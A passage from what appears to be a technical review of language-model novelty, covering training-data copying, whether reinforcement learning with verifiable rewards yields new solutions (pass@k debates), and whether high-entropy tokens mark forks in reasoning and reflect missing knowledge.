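Most of the model's ten-token sequences were therefore new, but it copied longer passages more often than people did. Its longest match averaged 6.2 tokens, compared with 4.7 for the human text, and its longest overall was 376 tokens, compared with 66. Many of the copied passages were software licences and boilerplate code. Larger models copied more, and the smallest, with 70 million parameters, had an average longest match of only 4.2 tokens.

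Decoding settings had a larger effect on novelty than model size did. At a temperature of 0.5, 71% of Pythia 12B's ten-token sequences were new, compared with 93% under ordinary sampling. Novelty figures, like entropy figures, therefore need to be reported with the decoding settings.

In the same study, Merrill and colleagues also measured the surprisal of Pythia 12B on held-out text. They compared tokens that completed an n-gram from the training data with tokens that followed a context from the training data but completed an n-gram that was not in it. For sequences longer than ten tokens, surprisal was roughly 50% lower when the training data contained the completed n-gram.

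This partly supports the idea that new text is harder to predict, but the comparison is biased toward that result. When a familiar context has a new completion, something else must have followed that context in the training data, and the model tends to give that other continuation more probability. Higher surprisal also does not show that the position had higher entropy, or that the uncertainty was epistemic.

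### Tracing a step to its source

Newer tools can search much larger training sets. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) covers all 4.6 trillion training tokens of an open 32-billion-parameter model, including the text from its later training. It uses a list of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows. The tool finds where a passage would fall in this list, and the longest match for the start of the passage is at one of the two neighbouring entries. It traces an average response of 458 tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

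One example from Liu, Blanton and colleagues is a line in a correct solution to a 2024 problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The line computes the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210, and it appears word for word in the model's post-training data. A solution can therefore contain steps that are in the corpus even if nobody has written the whole solution before. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the matching document caused the output. The model could have worked out the line for itself.

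Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *OLMoTrace* did poorly at finding the source of code snippets longer than 15 tokens when their variables had been renamed, according to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026). Each changed name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. This is a serious weakness for mathematics, because replacing x with t throughout a proof would make much of it look new.

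The reverse error is to count nonsense as new. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to rate phrases from *New Yorker* fiction and from passages by open models. A phrase counted as creative if a writer found it original, meaningful and right for its context. In the quarter of phrases with the highest n-gram novelty, about 91% of ratings did not meet that standard. This is partly because creative phrases are rare, as the writers rated only 7% of phrases as original. Phrases with higher n-gram novelty were more likely to be rated creative, but about a quarter of the creative phrases had below-average n-gram novelty, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses very common words.

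*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) scores novelty as the harmonic mean of n-gram originality and a quality score, so original nonsense scores low. A text with originality 0.9 and quality 0.1 scores only 0.18. For reasoning, correctness is the obvious measure of quality, but even a correct and original string of tokens may express an old idea.

### Whether reinforcement learning gives a model new solutions

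The largest body of evidence on newness to a model comes from a dispute about RLVR. Training of this kind clearly makes models solve more problems at the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also produces solutions that the base model could not have found. They usually measure this by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

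pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR versions on mathematics, code and problems with images. The RLVR models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model solved almost all the problems that its RLVR version solved. The researchers also read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it got right and found at least one valid argument for 24 of 25, so lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success.

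Yue and colleagues concluded that the RLVR models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Part of their evidence is that the RLVR models' solutions had low perplexity under the base model, where perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token (in nats). They infer that the base model was very likely to generate those solutions.

That inference is too strong. The 200-token text has a perplexity of only 1.11, but the model would almost never sample it. Perplexity is also an average, so a single decisive step can be very unlikely and barely change it. In a 1,000-token solution, lowering the probability of one token from near certainty to one in a million raises the perplexity by 1.4%. The analysis also covered only two problems. The pass@k results are much better evidence, because they show that the base model found correct solutions.

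### The replies of 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 can hide new solutions. RLVR commonly samples about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model would probably solve the problem within 256 attempts anyway, so further training on it hardly raises pass@256 but concentrates probability on solutions the model already favours, and rarer ones disappear. In their main experiment, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

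They then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Some of the gains could be luck, since a problem with a success rate of 0.3% has a 46% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. Their second experiment gives stronger evidence of gains. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training had no correct solutions to reinforce, so it could only make the failed attempts less likely.

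The full method built on this idea produced small net gains. Its pass@256 was between 0 and 0.4 percentage points above the base model's on three benchmarks. On AIME 2025 it was 10 points higher, but that is three problems out of 30.

Another remedy is to train the model with some solutions from a teacher. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that GRPO, a popular RLVR algorithm, compares each attempt with the average for its group. If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. They therefore added a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems in each of three rounds. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This supports Yue and colleagues more than the title suggests, because a teacher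 supplied the missing reasoning patterns, and they had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions adds new ones.

Others argue that a new ability can come from making old steps more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem that needs five independent steps. If each step succeeds 30% of the time, all five succeed in 0.24% of attempts. Raising each step's success rate to 70% raises the total to 17%. The team trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that the models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5%.

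Wang, Li and colleagues say that a model lacks a capability if exhaustive sampling finds no solution, but 128 attempts are not exhaustive. In their example, the untrained model has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Their experiment is good evidence that familiar steps can combine into solutions the untrained model almost never produced, but it does not show that the untrained model could not produce them.

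### Experiments with known training data

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the best evidence that RLVR can build new procedures, though in a small, artificial setting. The researchers trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". Solving the hard problems one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens allowed. A reward for correct final answers led the model to invent valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts.

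The starting model might have solved many of these problems with a longer token limit, so the shortcuts were new but the ability to reach the answers may not have been. Still, the researchers could check every step against the rules and knew that the initial training data had not taught the shortcuts as single steps. They found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on logic circuits. After training, it also applied one kind of shortcut that training had never required, correctly in seven of nine cases.

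In other experiments, knowing the individual steps was not enough for a model to learn to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model whose earlier training included some two-part problems learned to solve longer ones through reinforcement learning. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues, in which models did learn to combine skills through reinforcement learning.

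Qu (2026) offers a likely explanation in *Primitives and Paths*. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Applying them in that order turns 52817 into 28175 and then 58175. All the models in the table could do both operations almost perfectly before reinforcement learning. They differed in how many worked examples of combined operations they had seen.

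| Model | Combined examples | Solved within 64 attempts, before | Success per attempt, before | Success per attempt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 18% | 6% | 45% |
| | 300 | 89% | 75% | 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| | 100 | 63% | 55% | 98% |
| | 300 | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 7% | 5% | 31% |
| | 300 | 53% | 19% | 87% |

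Gemma with no combined examples had solved none of the test problems before training, but Qu found that it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those few successes among 128,000 attempts were apparently enough to start the learning. A score of zero on a benchmark therefore does not prove that there will be nothing to reward during training.

Qu concludes that we can't say whether RLVR creates new abilities without specifying what the base model could already do. This seems right and fits most of the results. On standard mathematics benchmarks, ordinary RLVR mainly makes existing solutions more frequent and loses some rare ones. In controlled tasks, the trained model can regularly produce solutions that the starting model did not produce in a thousand attempts, usually by combining or compressing steps the starting model could already do. No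 number of failed samples can show that a solution had zero probability before training, so experiments can't answer the strictest version of the question.

The two sides can read the same result differently. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% when a one-billion-parameter model was trained with RLVR on grade-school problems. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge before this training. The initial 94.5% supports that view for most of the problems, but the increase is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found and is, if anything, slight evidence of new solutions.

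### Newness changes with training

A step that is new to one checkpoint may be routine for the next. If training raises a step's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 0.9, its surprisal falls from 10 bits to 0.15. This happened with the shortcuts in the rewriting experiment. Abdulsalam and colleagues recorded when each shortcut first appeared and how often the model used it afterwards. The model found new shortcuts at the highest rate around iteration 10,000. By the end of training, most of the shortcuts in its solutions were ones it had used at earlier checkpoints, though these had never appeared in its initial training text.

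Training can also make a familiar approach new to a model by making it unlikely. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examined RLVR on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Training mostly reduced the probability of the opening moves of alternative solutions, and the model could still complete those solutions if it started on them. Likelihoods changed 11 to 16 times more at the opening than later. Such a solution is new to the model almost entirely in its first step, and the remaining steps may be quite predictable.

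Any comparison of uncertainty at new and familiar steps therefore has to use the checkpoint that generated the steps, before it was trained on them. A later checkpoint may assign a probability close to 1 to a step that was rare when the model first generated it.

In 2026, AI systems produced proofs that were new to the world, including one of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reported that the system behind that proof ran a non-public Anthropic model. Outsiders cannot easily measure how uncertain a model was at each step of such a proof, because the finished proof does not include the next-token probabilities from the run that found it, and they cannot recompute them without the model. They could run an open model on the published text, but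 that would measure how surprising the proof is to a different model, and someone may have rewritten the text for human readers.

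## Uncertain positions and branches in reasoning

A half-written proof might continue by induction or by contradiction, and much of what follows depends on that choice. Most tokens in a reasoning trace have no such effect, because they only complete a word, an equation or a stock phrase. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, by Wang and colleagues, proposes that the few high-entropy positions are where the reasoning branches. But entropy is also high where a model divides its probability between "so" and "thus", even though the argument may continue the same way after either word.

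Researchers had Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, solve problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 at T = 1, and calculated the entropy at more than a million token positions. It was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of them and above 0.672 nats at 20%. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so the next token was practically certain at half of the positions and about as uncertain as a coin toss, or more so, at roughly one in five. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy add almost nothing to the total entropy.

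Wang and colleagues then took every token that occurred more than 100 times and averaged the entropy of the positions where it appeared. Connectives such as "wait", "however" and "thus" had the highest averages, along with words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". Word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest.

This ranking does not show how many of the high-entropy positions contain connectives. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, counted connectives and formatting tokens in solutions by a small model trained on the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1. Only about a third of the top 20% of positions by entropy held a token from their list. *Mitigating Overthinking* also describes its high-entropy tokens as mainly transition words, but it ranked only complete English words, excluding symbols and word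 fragments.

### Temperature and training

Wang and colleagues tested whether the uncertain positions matter by giving them a different temperature from the rest. Lowering the temperature at positions with entropy above 0.672 nats hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at those positions worked far better than raising it at the others, where a higher temperature could produce nonsense.

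The result for higher temperatures would be much the same even if none of the uncertain positions were forks. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.999 and 1,000 others share the remaining 0.001. At T = 2, the model writes one of the others about half the time. Raising the temperature at thousands of such positions ruins a text, whereas a choice between "so" and "thus" is harmless at any temperature.

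Qwen3-8B does worse at lower temperatures, which is better evidence that variety at uncertain positions is useful, at least for this model. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026), it solved 50% of the AIME 2024 problems with greedy decoding and 69% with ordinary sampling. The two methods nearly always pick the same token where the model is almost certain, so the difference must come mostly from positions where it is less certain. But another eight-billion-parameter model scored 80% with both methods.

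In the best-known experiment from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang and colleagues used RLVR to train each of three base models in two separate runs, one using every token and one using only tokens at the 20% of positions with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives average accuracy and answer length over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Length, all tokens | Length, top 20% |
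|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |

The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the 32B model went from 45.6% to 56.7%. Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results than training on all of them.

Training can leave out four fifths of the tokens with little harm because near-certain tokens barely affect the update even when they are included. When training makes a sampled token more likely, it raises that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. For a token at 0.999 the factor is 0.001, and for one of two equally likely tokens it is 0.5. Uncertain tokens therefore dominate the update, whether they are forks in the reasoning or choices between synonyms. This does not explain why leaving out the other tokens helps the larger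 models. Wang and colleagues suggest that it keeps the model exploring. The models' answers also became 24% to 61% longer, which may be a cause of the higher accuracy or only a side effect.

RLVR changed little about which positions were most uncertain. Wang and colleagues took text generated by the trained 14B model and identified the 20% of positions with the highest entropy under that model and under its base model. The two sets overlapped by 86.67%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The positions that started with the highest entropy also tended to gain the most entropy during training.

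Weighting tokens by margin raises accuracy too. Liu and colleagues object that entropy can be high even when one token is much more likely than any other, so they score tokens by margin instead. A token scores 0 if the margin at its position is at least 0.9, and 1 if it is at most 0.3. A token with a score of 1 gets four times as much credit for a successful solution as a token with a score of 0, and a quarter as much blame for a failed one. With a two-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 29.4% under ordinary GRPO to 36.0%, and it rose for all five random selections of training problems.

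However, the answers also became almost three times as long on average, and Liu and colleagues could not separate the effect of length from the effect of better credit assignment. They did not compare margin with entropy, and they explicitly do not claim that margin finds forks better. A small margin has the same weakness as high entropy, because two synonyms can have nearly equal probabilities.

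Length also matters when choosing training data. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds up the entropy of the top 0.5% of tokens in each solution and keeps the solutions with the highest sums. A model trained on the best fifth of the data by this measure averaged 31.3% on seven sets of mathematics problems, compared with 23.9% for a random fifth. Keeping the longest solutions instead gave 29.1%, so length alone produced about two thirds of the gain. Averaging the entropy of the same top tokens, rather than summing it, did not separate good solutions from bad ones at all.

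### Connectives and content

A model that has just finished a calculation may be unsure whether to write "Wait", "So" or the result itself. Papamichalis and Ruane separate these choices by dividing the vocabulary into scaffold tokens (connectives, discourse markers and formatting) and everything else, which they call content. If s is the total probability of the scaffold tokens at a position, then

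H = H_b(s) + s × H_S + (1 − s) × H_C

where H_b(s) = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s) is the uncertainty about whether a scaffold token comes next. H_S is the entropy among the scaffold tokens once their probabilities have been rescaled to add up to 1, and H_C is the same for content.

Suppose that at one position "Wait" and "So" have a probability of 1/4 each and "12" has 1/2. The total entropy is 1 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 bits, but the content entropy is zero because "12" is the only content the model might write. If "12" and "7" have a probability of 1/2 each at another position, the total is only 1 bit, but all of it is uncertainty about the result. Total entropy ranks the first position higher, even though the second is where the calculation could go wrong.

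Papamichalis and Ruane construct a more extreme pair of positions, in which the one with higher total entropy has a content entropy of 0.08 nats and the other has 1.34 nats. Less extreme reversals also occur in real models. When two positions were chosen at random, the one with higher total entropy had lower content entropy in about 13% to 23% of cases, depending on the model.

The next table shows how the average entropy splits when different models read the same reference solutions to grade-school problems. The last column is the share of the top 20% of positions that Papamichalis and Ruane classify as scaffold-driven.

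| Model | Whether to write scaffold | Which scaffold token | Which content | Scaffold-driven share of top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8% | 6% | 86% | 0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 11% | 10% | 79% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19% | 8% | 74% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 18% | 15% | 67% | 28% |
| The same, trained on R1 traces | 19% | 21% | 60% | 41% |

Connectives therefore account for more of the uncertainty in models trained for reasoning, which most fork research uses. But even in the last row, most of the entropy is about content. Choosing the top 20% by content entropy would keep 60% of that model's positions and replace the rest.

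Whether to ignore the scaffold part depends on whether connectives influence what follows. "Wait" might lead the model to check its work, and "So" might lead it to a conclusion. In the R1-trained model, Papamichalis and Ruane measured 0.81 nats (about 1.2 bits) of mutual information between the connective and the first content token after it, so the connective carries a good deal of information about the next content word. Some of that information could be grammatical, since "because" and "wait" call for different words even in the same argument. The measurement also covers only the first content token, so it doesn't show whether the choice of connective changes the answer.

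The distinction between total and content entropy has not yet made a difference in training. Papamichalis and Ruane ran GRPO on a model with half a billion parameters. Within eight attempts, the model solved 43% of problems with a bonus for total entropy, 38% with a bonus for content entropy, and 40% with no bonus. The standard errors were 5 to 8 points, so no method clearly beat another. The test was weak, because in related runs the models solved so few problems that most groups of attempts contained nothing to learn from. They measured no model larger than three billion parameters.

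Another of their experiments is evidence against treating the most uncertain tokens as the essential ones. They removed every sentence that restated the answer from a solution, deleted half of the remaining tokens, and asked the R1-trained model to answer from what was left. The model was right 41% of the time with the full solutions, and equally often with a random unbroken half. With the half of the tokens that had the highest surprisal, it was right only 8% of the time, and selecting by entropy gave nearly the same result. Broken text is hard to use, which puts any method that picks single tokens at a disadvantage, but a random scattering of tokens still did better, at 12%.

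### Planning phrases and mathematical symbols

If high entropy marks changes of direction, many high-entropy tokens should belong to phrases such as "let's try a different approach". In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched for such phrases automatically. They collected sequences of three to five words or tokens from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted every token in these phrases as a planning token.

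More than half of the planning tokens were in the top 30% by entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. The second figure depends heavily on how rare planning tokens are, so a low value is not necessarily evidence against entropy as a marker of planning. If planning tokens made up 2% of all tokens, they could fill at most 7% of the top 30%, even if every one of them had high entropy.

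The method also finds only common phrases. An unusual substitution that works for one equation may be the decisive step in a solution, but the method would count it as execution because it appears in few other solutions. So the true share of forks among high-entropy tokens could be well above 10%. But Wang, Xu and colleagues looked at the other high-entropy tokens in one example and found mostly variation in phrasing, which supports their view that entropy alone is a poor guide.

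A four-billion-parameter model trained with extra credit for planning tokens scored 65.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 60.0% under GRPO. Results with a Llama model were mixed. Training that prioritizes high-entropy tokens, small-margin tokens or planning phrases can beat training that credits all tokens equally, even though these three rules select quite different tokens. A training improvement is therefore weak evidence that a rule has found the tokens where reasoning really branches.

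The method in *Fork-Think with Confidence* generates the first 2,048 tokens of a solution greedily, picks one position and samples 32 continuations from there. The most common tokens at the chosen positions were mathematical symbols such as "=", "+", "a" and "(x". On AIME 2024, 83% of the forks fell in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one. Al-Khalili and colleagues take this as a sign that the method finds important points. However, they do not report what share of all positions fall there, which could also be a large majority in a competition solution.

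There is a further problem with the formula. The method picks the position with the lowest "confidence", which it defines as the average log-probability of the ten most likely tokens:

c = (1/10) Σ log p_j

When the ten probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, c is highest, at −2.3, if all ten tokens are equally likely. If one token has a probability of 0.991 and the other nine have 0.001 each, c is −6.2. So c is lowest where the model is nearly certain, the opposite of what Al-Khalili and colleagues intend. If their program follows the published formula, that would explain why the forks are symbols inside equations, where Wang and colleagues found very low entropy.

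It would also mean that the 83% is not evidence about uncertain positions. The choice of position seems to have mattered little anyway. With one model on AIME 2024, forking at the lowest c, the highest c or the highest entropy each gave 86.0% accuracy.

### Measuring whether one token changes the answer

*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) tests directly whether a position is a fork by swapping the token and checking whether the continuations differ. It uses entropy only to find candidate positions, because entropy can also be high where the alternatives are just forms of the same word, such as "company" and "company's".

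*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* applied its resampling method to every position in answers by GPT-3.5, regardless of entropy. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%. They then looked for sudden changes in the outcome distribution along the text. The share of questions with at least one such change ranged from 0% in a coin-flip puzzle to 63% in a task that joins the last letters of names. It was 27% for grade-school arithmetic and 43% for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

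Some forks occurred where one would expect. A question about an actress depended on who was born on a certain date, and the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Other forks occurred at tokens that seem unimportant. In an arithmetic problem about electricity, the most common answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or "by" after "weekly consumption". *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives similar examples from a small Llama model, including one in which a comma after "There are 4 friends" led to a solution that did not count the birthday host.

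The researchers also estimated how often an answer survives sampling, meaning that no alternative token along the way would have drastically changed the answer distribution. Average survival was 18% for grade-school arithmetic and 13% for MMLU. Survival can be this low even if no single position is likely to produce such a change. If each of 100 positions has a 2% chance of a token that does, survival is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

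With only 30 continuations, however, some apparent changes are noise. If an answer's true probability is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 9 percentage points. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated the analysis on 100 MMLU questions with two open eight-billion-parameter models, using 200 continuations per alternative, and 1,000 for two of the questions. With that many samples, the answer distribution was smooth apart from a few sharp jumps. The remaining fluctuations shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as sampling noise should.

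This supports the existence of forks but suggests they are rarer than the earlier graphs indicated. It also means that most positions, including many uncertain ones, have little effect on the answer. It is unclear whether the same holds for long solutions to hard problems, because *Forking Fast* used multiple-choice questions and continuations of at most 1,536 tokens.

### How much a confident token can change

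None of these resampling studies directly measures how well entropy predicts a fork, but probability theory sets a limit. Let V be the probability that the model will end with a certain answer, and suppose it now writes a token that had probability p. If the answer's probability is V₁ after that token and V₀ on average after the others, then

V = pV₁ + (1 − p)V₀

and so V₁ − V = (1 − p)(V₁ − V₀). The change can't be larger than 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.99 can therefore shift the chance of any answer by at most one percentage point.

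So a single token can cause a large jump only if it was not nearly certain, which means a fork needs some uncertainty, though perhaps not much. An alternative with a probability of 5% might lead to a completely different answer, but if one token has the other 95%, the entropy is only 0.2 nats, far below the threshold of 0.672.

Small uncertainties can also add up. If 100 tokens each have a probability of 0.99, their joint probability is 37%, so together they could shift the chance of an answer by up to 63 percentage points. Yet if each position has only one alternative token, the entropy at each position is just 0.06 nats. A step may therefore decide the outcome even though every position in it has low entropy.

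*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) looks for such steps by prompting the model for its answer at up to 16 line breaks. At each break, the method adds a phrase such as "So the final answer is" and records the distribution of the next token. It then calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between this distribution and the one from the previous break. The same formula measures ensemble disagreement between two variants, but here it compares one model at two points in a text. It therefore measures how far the new step changed the predicted answer, not how much the model has failed to learn.

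To check the method, the researchers sampled 16 completions from every line break to estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer from there. In one AIME 2025 solution by a 32-billion-parameter model, they compared the ten positions ranked highest by their method with the ten ranked highest by a measure they call entropy. The changes in the chance of success added up to 1.56 at the positions chosen by their method and 0.44 at those chosen by entropy. Six of the ten entropy positions came after the point where all completions were already correct.

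The example is striking but covers only one solution. The paper's "entropy" is actually the average surprisal of the tokens in a segment, so it can miss a position where the model was uncertain but wrote a likely token. The wider comparison is more convincing because some version of the new method ranked first in all eight combinations of models and benchmarks.

Uncertainty still provides some information about forks. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) cut reasoning traces at the positions with the largest jumps in entropy and let the model continue from there. This produced 1.36 times as many distinct final answers as cutting at the positions with the smallest jumps. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* cites an earlier experiment in which forking at surprising tokens beat forking at random by 2.1 percentage points. In *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding*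 (2026), 79.2% of the steps identified as forks had higher entropy than their run's average. These modest effects suggest that entropy is useful for narrowing down the candidates but unreliable for any single position.

Most of these tests also detect a fork only if it can change the final answer. If induction and contradiction both lead to a valid proof, the chance of success is the same on either path, so a measure based on outcomes would miss the choice. Someone looking for new arguments may care about exactly this kind of fork.

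### Forks, missing knowledge and new paths

Nearly all of this research uses the probabilities of one model at a time, so it can't show whether the uncertainty at a fork is epistemic. The uncertainty about the actress's name is clearly epistemic, because only one of the two was born on that date. The choice between induction and contradiction could be aleatoric. The parenthesis is harder to classify. Either wording was acceptable, so the uncertainty about the token seems aleatoric, but the problem has only one right answer, and a better model would presumably reach it with or without the parenthesis.

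Wang and colleagues lean towards an aleatoric explanation, suggesting that the high-entropy tokens are the ones that were inherently uncertain in the pre-training text. The 86.67% overlap seems to fit this, since the uncertainty stayed in the same places through more than a thousand training steps. But the overlap only shows that the base and trained models were uncertain at the same positions. They could still have favoured different tokens there, which would count as disagreement in an ensemble. Rewarding correct final answers is also an inefficient way to teach a model facts it lacks, so the uncertainty might persist even if it were epistemic.

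A different path is also not necessarily new to the model. "Wait" may lead to a path that the model takes in a large share of its attempts, and the planning phrases of Wang, Xu and colleagues are common by definition. *Forking Paths* follows only alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, which the model would choose, on average, at least once in every 20 attempts from that point. A new approach would probably begin with a less likely token, as in the Countdown experiments, where training had made the opening moves of alternative solutions rare. The 5% cut-off would exclude such an opening, even if it led to the only correct solution.

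## Uncertainty in code, names and technical terms

A birth date has one correct value, so a model that is unsure of it probably lacks knowledge, whereas "so" and "thus" are interchangeable in most arguments. Ahdritz and colleagues looked for tokens that reflect missing knowledge by highlighting where the entropies of LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 30B differed in Wikipedia passages. When the larger model was almost certain and the smaller one was not, the token tended to be part of a date, a person's name or a technical term. They call this observation qualitative, and it comes from reading the highlighted passages rather than counting tokens. It also depends on the size of the larger model, because they expect bigger models to recognise subtler patterns, such as obscure idioms and archaic verb forms, which would add to the tokens that count as epistemic.

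### Counts by word frequency and token type

The closest available measurement comes from research on reading, which uses surprisal to predict how long people spend on each word. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) tested four older model families on four collections of text and sorted the words into fifths by frequency. Small and large models differed most on the rarest fifth, where the large models had much lower surprisal. Some of the small models' surprisal at rare words is therefore epistemic, because a better model can remove it.

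The Pythia models show how the gap develops, because their developers published checkpoints throughout training. In the first 256 steps, models of every size mainly learned frequent tokens. They learned rarer words later, and from about step 2,000 the larger models predicted these words better than the smaller models did.

In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) found that larger models gave especially low surprisal to nouns, adjectives and named entities. They attribute this to memorised sequences. For instance, a model that has seen enough writing about pop music will predict "Presley" after "Elvis".

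Memorised facts explain only part of the difference. When Oh and colleagues cut the context to the most recent 49, 24 or 9 tokens, the surprisal of rare words rose more in the larger models. Larger models evidently make more use of distant context, which may include an earlier mention of the same name.

*The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) found that surprisal tracked word frequency less closely in larger models and after longer training. A word that was hard for GPT-2 to predict may be easy for a current model, so the older results probably now apply only to much rarer words.

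*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined five recent reasoning models' solutions to AIME problems and difficult science questions. It sorted the tokens into word-like text, punctuation and formatting, mathematical symbols, and digits. Word-like tokens had the lowest average certainty in all five models and on all four measures.

Digits had lower uncertainty than words in worked solutions, where most digits are copied from the problem or follow from the previous line. Dates are a typical case of missing knowledge, however, and a birth year in an encyclopedia article often can't be inferred from the preceding text. The word-like category also combines names with connectives such as "wait", and the measures don't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

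### First pieces and first mentions

Most rare words have no token of their own, so a model writes them in pieces. Suppose a model has to complete "The green mineral with the formula Cu₂CO₃(OH)₂ is", and the answer, "malachite", takes three tokens. The probabilities here are invented. At the first position, "mal" and "az" (for azurite) have 1/4 each, two other openings have 1/8 each, and four more have 1/16 each:

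H = 2 × ¼ × 2 + 2 × ⅛ × 3 + 4 × 1/16 × 4 = 2.75 bits

After "mal", there is little left to decide.

| Piece | Probability | Entropy at its position (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| "mal" | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| "ach" | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| "ite" | 0.999 | 0.01 |

The uncertainty at "mal" is epistemic, because the formula identifies the mineral and a better model would predict it confidently. After "Her ring was set with a piece of", the same probabilities could reflect aleatoric uncertainty. The other two pieces would be nearly certain in both sentences, since they only finish the spelling.

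If sampling draws "az" instead, the model will complete "azurite" just as confidently. The answer is then wrong, but only the first piece has high entropy. Averaging over the pieces gives 0.97 bits, which hides much of that uncertainty. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026), which studies models that write configurations for network equipment, avoids this by giving each word the entropy of its most uncertain piece. For "malachite" that would be 2.75 bits.

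Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in real text. For words of two, three and four tokens, the later pieces had higher average certainty than the first in every model. They suggest that the first piece helps select the word and the rest complete it. The choice can also come later. After "chrys", for example, both "chrysocolla" and "chrysoprase" may still be plausible. Leaving the later pieces out of a response's average score did not consistently make it a better predictor of correct answers.

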